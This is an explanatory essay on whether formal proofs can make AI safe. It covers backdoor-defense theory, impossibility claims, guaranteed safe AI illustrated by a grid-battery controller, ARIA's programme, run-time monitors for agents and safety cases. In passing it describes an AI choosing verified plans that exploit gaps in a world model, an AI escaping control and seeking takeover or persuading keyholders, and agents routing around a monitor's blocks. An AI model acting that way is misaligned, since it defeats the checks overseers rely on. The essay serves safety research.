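The trick works because addition has a known structure. The 2024 paper proves similar results when the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple patterns. Nobody has shown that good answers to ordinary questions have such a structure.

Another defense is to check each input as it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues consider an attacker who changes a function's answer on a randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender sees the whole function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. If the original function comes from a class that is easy to learn from examples, the defender can use the answers on other inputs to predict what the function should output on this one, then compare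 that with its actual output. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense works for all programs of moderate size.

How the backdoor got into the network also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only label training examples according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and defender's success rose together for a learnable rule, and both stayed at chance for a hard one. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be difficult to get, and the argument doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the randomness of training.

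All these papers assume that someone planted the backdoor deliberately. They don't show that ordinary training produces hidden goals with cryptographic protection.

### Two broader impossibility claims

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) starts from an "enumeration paradox." Developers use machine learning because they can't list every rule for good behavior, but Yao argues that safe training needs examples covering every rule, which would require the list. This overlooks that people can label examples without having a list of rules. They can recognize a cat without being able to define one, and they can often recognize a harmful answer the same way. The examples may still miss important cases, but that is a risk rather than a logical contradiction.

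Yao also claims five mathematical barriers. One is that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which is essentially the known worst-case hardness of proving that no counterexample exists. Another is that safe systems have "measure zero", meaning that a randomly chosen system would almost certainly be unsafe. But developers don't choose systems at random. Networks in which one particular weight is exactly zero also have measure zero, and anyone can make one by setting that weight. The other three concern the scarcity of data about rare disasters, the amount of information in safety rules, and a conflict between training for capability and training for safety. These are reasons to expect proofs to be difficult, but they don't rule out proving the safety of a system designed for it.

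Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a measure of how far a piece of data can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. Here $x$ records one decision by an AI system, including its input and the policy it should follow, and $P(x)$ means that the decision complies with the policy. Hasan proves that in any sound formal system, once $n$ is large enough, there is no proof of any statement of the form

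$$P(x) \text{ and } K(x) > n.$$

If there were a proof that $K(x) > n$ for some $x$, a short program could search through all proofs, find the first one of this form and output its $x$. That program would need only a fixed number of bits plus roughly $\log n$ bits to specify $n$. For large $n$ this total is less than $n$, so $K(x)$ could not be greater than $n$.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the second half of the statement, $K(x) > n$, is unprovable on its own. Suppose the policy requires only that a record end in zero. It may be impossible to prove that a random million-digit record is complex, but checking its last digit is enough to show whether it complies. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision instead of relying on a general verifier. That can be useful, but if the conclusion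 were right, some compliant decisions would have no proof to attach.

### Computation, evidence and the missing specification

Rice's theorem and the hardness results are limits on computation. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every system, and the hardness results rule out one that is always fast, so developers have to restrict the systems they build or accept a verifier that rejects some good ones. Undetectable backdoors are also mainly a computational obstacle, because they depend on problems that are too hard to solve in practice. Faster computers won't remove these limits, but a different design or training method can avoid some of them.

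Other obstacles come from missing evidence. A system can pass any finite set of tests and still behave differently in untested cases, and customers may not know how a company generated its random numbers. In an example from Großmann, the missing evidence is about the world. An AI system helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which seems harmless. Later, a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar bond, so the same help could now be misused. Access to the system's weights would not have revealed this risk.

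The lack of a specification is a separate obstacle, and none of these theorems proves it is permanent. Most of them assume a precise property and concern whether anyone can verify it. Großmann points out that people disagree about what AI systems should do and that their views change over time, partly because of the systems themselves. If people come to accept that AI agents make decisions on their own, a certificate based on their earlier views may remain mathematically valid but no longer describe what they want. One proposed answer is to align AI with principles that people agree on through a fair process, but then somebody has to specify what makes a process fair.

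## Can proofs about an AI's outputs and surroundings make up for the missing proof about its goals?

If developers can't prove what an AI system is trying to achieve, they could instead check each of its proposals before letting it act. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes three components for this. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then tries to prove that a proposed plan or program meets the specification in the world model, and only proposals with a proof go ahead.

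Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already argued in *Provably safe systems* for building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) that provably meets requirements written by people. They expected this to become feasible soon because AI would do much of the proving, and they called it the only way to guarantee that such AI is safe and controlled.

With $\pi$ for the proposed plan or program, the statement to be proved is roughly

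$$\text{for every } w \text{ in } W \text{ and every } s \text{ in } S, \quad \Pr_w[\text{harm} \mid s, \pi] \le q.$$

$W$ contains every world model that the developers can't rule out, $S$ contains the possible starting states, and $q$ is the highest acceptable probability of harm. The formula has no term for the AI that proposed $\pi$. A program has the same effects whatever the goals of the AI that wrote it, so nobody has to work out whether that AI is the equivalent of a coin seeker or an agent that just runs right.

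### A controller for part of a power grid

Ammann (2026) proposes grid balancing as one of the uses in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency for ambitious research. In a much simpler example than a real grid, a small island's grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz. If a power plant fails, demand exceeds supply, so the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. Below 49 hertz, automatic equipment starts to cut off customers. An AI system has written a program that controls a set of batteries, and the operator wants a proof that the frequency will stay above 49 hertz.

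The world model is one equation:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{50}{2HS}\,(P_{\text{supply}} - P_{\text{demand}}).$$

$S$ is the capacity of the spinning generators, here 1,000 megawatts, and $H$, here 4 seconds, measures the energy stored in their rotation. If a plant supplying 100 megawatts fails, the frequency falls by 0.625 hertz per second. If the frequency starts no lower than 49.8 hertz and the batteries replace the missing power within half a second, it falls by at most 0.31 hertz, to no lower than about 49.49. The verifier has to prove that the program gives the right command in time from every permitted starting state.

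If the program contains a neural network, a direct proof may take too much computation. Ammann suggests neural certificates, which are modern versions of the Lyapunov function. Such a function $V$ assigns a number to every state of the grid, somewhat like the height of a ball in a bowl. Suppose that $V$ is at most 1 in every state the grid could be in just after a plant fails, that it is above 1 in every state with a frequency below 49 hertz, and that it never rises while the program is running. Then the frequency can't fall below 49 hertz. A second network can learn a suitable $V$, and the verifier only has to check these three conditions for every state in the region, which is usually much easier than finding $V$.

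For the guarantee to hold on the actual island, several other things must be true:

- No more than 100 megawatts fail at once. If two such plants fail together, the frequency drops below 49 hertz in less than a second.
- Enough generators are spinning. If solar panels have replaced three quarters of them, the frequency falls four times as fast and passes 49 hertz before the batteries respond.
- The batteries are charged, the sensors are accurate, and nobody has tampered with the commands.
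- The program that runs is the one in the proof.
- The specification covers what people need. A program could also keep the frequency up by disconnecting a hospital, since lower demand balances the grid just as well as higher supply.

The first assumption failed in Britain in August 2019. After a lightning strike, a wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators disconnected at almost the same time. The grid operator held enough reserve to replace the largest single source, but the combined loss was greater. The grid's frequency fell below 49 hertz, and automatic equipment cut off about a million customers.

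*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes such boundaries as the conditions under which formal evidence means anything. But they also mean that the proof makes the AI's goals irrelevant only to the effects that the world model and specification cover. If a few of the programs that pass the verifier would cause a blackout through something missing from the world model, an AI that wanted a blackout could pick one every time, just as an attacker who knows a harmful prompt can keep using it. For effects that aren't covered, people still depend on the AI not to look for a way around the model and specification.

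The same problem arises when AI helps to write the world model or the specification. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof even from a dishonest source, but it can't detect a misleading description of the grid. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people's trust has to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. One of the programme's open questions is how much its methods depend on the AI systems being aligned and reliable.

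### Where the world model would have to come from

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, compares guaranteed safe AI with the models that structural engineers use to estimate how much force a bridge can bear. These models are useful, but they are much weaker than the formal guarantees that guaranteed safe AI is meant to provide about what an AI will cause in the physical world. Dickson objects that nobody has adequate models of biology or society, that data about the starting state are unreliable, and that proofs of this kind have no precedent.

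In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro replied that it is worth understanding why so few people have adopted formal methods, and that he expects a difficult transition in which people may die. But he thinks the past may be a poor guide, because attackers will become much more powerful and AI much better at mathematics. He also argues that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, instead of trying to verify existing ones.

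The reply is strongest for software. A processor's designers build it to follow a mathematical model, and a program can start from a known state. Since the exchange, AI systems have also proved properties of more than a hundred existing software libraries. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), whose writer worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015, suggests that their time may finally have come. Dickson's third objection is therefore now weak for software. But it was mainly about the physical world, and a proof that a library never misuses memory doesn't predict anything outside the computer.

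For power grids, vehicles and other machines, engineers know the main physical laws, and the proofs about collision avoidance for airliners are a partial precedent. Repeated measurement also makes unreliable starting data less of a problem. A grid controller measures the frequency many times a second, so an error in the first measurement doesn't have hours to grow. The model needs to be accurate, within some margin of error, only until the next few measurements.

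The difficulty increases when people are part of the system. Discussing self-driving cars, Omohundro mentions that someone could take control of several vehicles and block roads to extort money. A proof that each car brakes in time doesn't prevent this. Omohundro therefore wants formal models at several levels and a proof of overall safety, which manufacturers would publish as a certificate that others could check by machine. Engineers can model the lower levels, such as the brakes and the software, but a model of how criminals or a city's traffic will respond would be much less reliable.

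Omohundro proposes proving that no adversary in a specified class can break a stated safety rule, such as one against leaking cryptographic keys. This works well in cryptography, where the class can be everyone with less than a certain amount of computing power. But Spectre and row-hammer showed that attackers can use channels that the definition of the class leaves out.

In biology, Dickson's objections mostly hold. Nobody designed the human body to be verifiable, so engineers can't take Omohundro's advice and redesign it. No available model can calculate what an arbitrary new molecule will do to every person who might be exposed to it. Engineers could prove that a DNA synthesizer refuses every sequence on a list of known dangers, but that proof is about software, and a dangerous sequence missing from the list would get through.

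Errors also accumulate when nobody can correct them quickly. Suppose an epidemic grows by between 20 and 25 percent a day. After 60 days, the higher rate produces almost twelve times as many cases as the lower one. The guarantee stays valid if $W$ includes both rates and everything in between, but the wider the set of models, the fewer plans the verifier can approve. If the set included every possible reaction of society, the verifier couldn't rule out that a newspaper article would start a riot, so it would have to reject all newspaper articles.

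For climate, epidemics, ecosystems and the economy, the programme aims to make scientific models more formal and easier to audit, and Ammann doesn't promise certified AI decisions. Where causes are uncertain, the aim may be to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct. This is much more modest than what Tegmark and Omohundro set out to do in 2023, and easier to defend against Dickson.

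A different objection concerns AI that never goes through the verifier. Some people hope to avoid the problem of goals by building AI only as a tool that answers questions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls this unstable, because someone will soon turn the tool into an agent by asking it which action would be best, having it write the answer as commands for a robot, and repeating this in a loop. The talk considers verification an important part of a larger portfolio but warns against promising too much. The same loop could bypass a verifier, since a proof about approved plans doesn't stop anyone from running the AI without the verifier. Guaranteed safe AI therefore also needs an institution that can make people use it.

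### Why ARIA changed its programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was the main attempt to put the proposal into practice. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a gatekeeper that blocks unverified outputs.

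ARIA announced a change of direction in November 2025. The second version of the thesis, which Ammann published on 20 May 2026, gives two reasons for it. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA canceled a planned project to train specialized models and moved its £18 million to software tools for formal modeling and proof. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

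The first reason is good news for the technical side of the proposal, presumably because general-purpose models had become good enough at formal work to make specialized ones less necessary. The second is a setback for the political side, because a gatekeeper that only cautious developers use doesn't protect anyone from other developers.

The programme, due to end in late 2027, now starts with cybersecurity. Ammann points to HACMS, a US military research programme in which hired testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a piloted helicopter, and verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood them. Energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools improve. For some of these uses, the thesis proposes a monitor that hands control to a backup when necessary, as in aircraft. It also proposes checking during operation whether new measurements still fit the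 world model. On the island, such a check could reveal, before a plant failed, that too few generators were spinning.

In the thesis, too, specifications depend on more than technical judgment. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whose interests come first, such as which neighborhoods lose power if the batteries run out. ARIA is funding research on how the affected people could take part in these decisions. One form of specification in the thesis limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. That baseline already caused trouble in the case of the assistant that kept quiet about a gas alarm. By the same standard, a battery controller that stood idle while the frequency collapsed would have done no harm, so a fixed limit of 49 hertz is the better rule for a grid.

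Proofs about infrastructure avoid part of the problem of proving an AI's goals, because they don't need a model of the AI. If engineers prove that nobody without a valid key can send commands to the grid, the result covers human criminals and hostile AI alike. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* suggests that an AI that had copied itself out of its developers' control might find it harder to take over if the grid were better protected than ordinary threats would justify. Such protection closes only some routes, since an AI could still persuade someone who has a key to help it.

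Others in the field have moved in the same direction. By late 2025, a newsletter that used to report on progress in guaranteed safe AI had taken the name *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025), and its writer had a grant to work on strategy for AI security. Security experts give this work some priority, but not the highest. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research. These leaders ranked proofs of security properties, such as proofs that an AI can't send data out without permission, ninth in importance. Permission systems for AI agents came third. In a separate ranking for cost-effectiveness, proofs weren't among the top six. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company whose products are closely related to the recommendation on formal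 verification.

### Checking an agent's actions against rules

An AI agent that books travel or handles customer accounts has no world model as simple as the grid's, but its actions are easy to record. Its plan is a sequence of steps $a_1, \dots, a_n$, such as opening a file or sending a payment, and a program can check the sequence against formal rules before or during execution. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on this and related approaches.

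One rule they mention is that authentication must come before access to data. A simple formal version is

$$\text{if } a_i \text{ reads customer data, then some earlier } a_j \text{ is a successful login.}$$

This formula allows the agent to read Ben's data once Anna has logged in, an error that is easy to miss. It should have required a login by the customer whose data the agent reads.

Language models often make mistakes of this kind when they translate ordinary language into formal rules. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark for translation into PDDL, a language for describing which actions are possible and what each one changes. Such translations usually follow the formal language's grammar, but only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of those in the benchmark had the right meaning. Even a much better translator would need supervision. If it translated each rule correctly nine times out of ten and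 its mistakes were independent, it would get every rule in a ten-rule policy right only about 35 percent of the time.

Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring during operation the most mature method. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by about 65 percent. But even correct rules don't settle what happens after the monitoring software blocks a step, and the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. Harm can come from several steps that are each allowed. For example, if a rule limits each refund to $500, an agent can still pay out $800 in two refunds of $400.

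They therefore recommend measuring the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and without breaking a rule. In a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, the monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe step, the agents found another, and each attempt had some chance of getting through, as with repeated attacks on a chatbot.

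Many of the tasks in that 95 percent may simply have failed without causing harm. But the result shows that these agents can lack a safe state to return to, unlike the controllers for which run-time monitoring works well. A taxiing aircraft can brake, and a backup can take over from the battery program. An agent that has canceled a customer's old flight and then can't book the new one has no such option. The monitor would have to check before the cancellation whether the agent could finish the whole task within the rules, which requires a model of what the airline's system will do next.

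The figures are weak evidence. The 5 percent result comes from a single study that nobody has independently replicated. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, meaning that further studies will probably produce quite different numbers.

### A proof as one part of a safety case

A proof in the grid example supports one claim, while the operator has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to switch on. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power often set out such decisions in a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define this as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and explains why the evidence supports each one. For the battery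 controller, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In the world model, the frequency stays above 49 hertz | A machine-checked proof |
| The world model matches this grid | Measurements from past failures |
| The installed program is the one in the proof | Digital signatures and inspections |
| The specification includes what customers need | Review by the operator, hospitals and residents |

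The main claim holds only if all four of these claims are true. If each independently had a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be about 81 percent. A perfect proof would make the first claim certain but raise the overall chance only to about 86 percent. After that, the operator would gain more from improving the measurements or the specification than from further work on the proof.

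For a language model, developers can support far fewer of the claims with proofs. Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven kinds of evidence, alongside test results, expert judgment and data from actual use. Traditional safety cases rely on a precise specification and known hazards, but developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. There may also be no agreed right answer to test the model against, so in some safety cases developers argue only that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces. That comparison can be enough to justify using the model, but it is weak evidence of safety if nobody ever showed that the old system was safe.

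Lee and colleagues say that safety cases are becoming central to AI governance. Developers use them to show how they accounted for risks in design and testing, and regulators use them to check a system before approving it. A safety case doesn't have to contain a formal proof, and today's methods couldn't prove the central claim that a large model won't pursue harmful goals. Proofs could support narrower claims, for example that the software around a model blocks every network connection that isn't on an approved list.

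Safety cases for AI also go out of date quickly. Many companies build their products on another company's language model, and as Lee and colleagues note, the product owner can't control when the supplier changes that model. A proof that relies on the old model's weights doesn't apply to the new one, and the old test results may not either. A proof about the surrounding software can remain valid after the change if it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the model's behavior.
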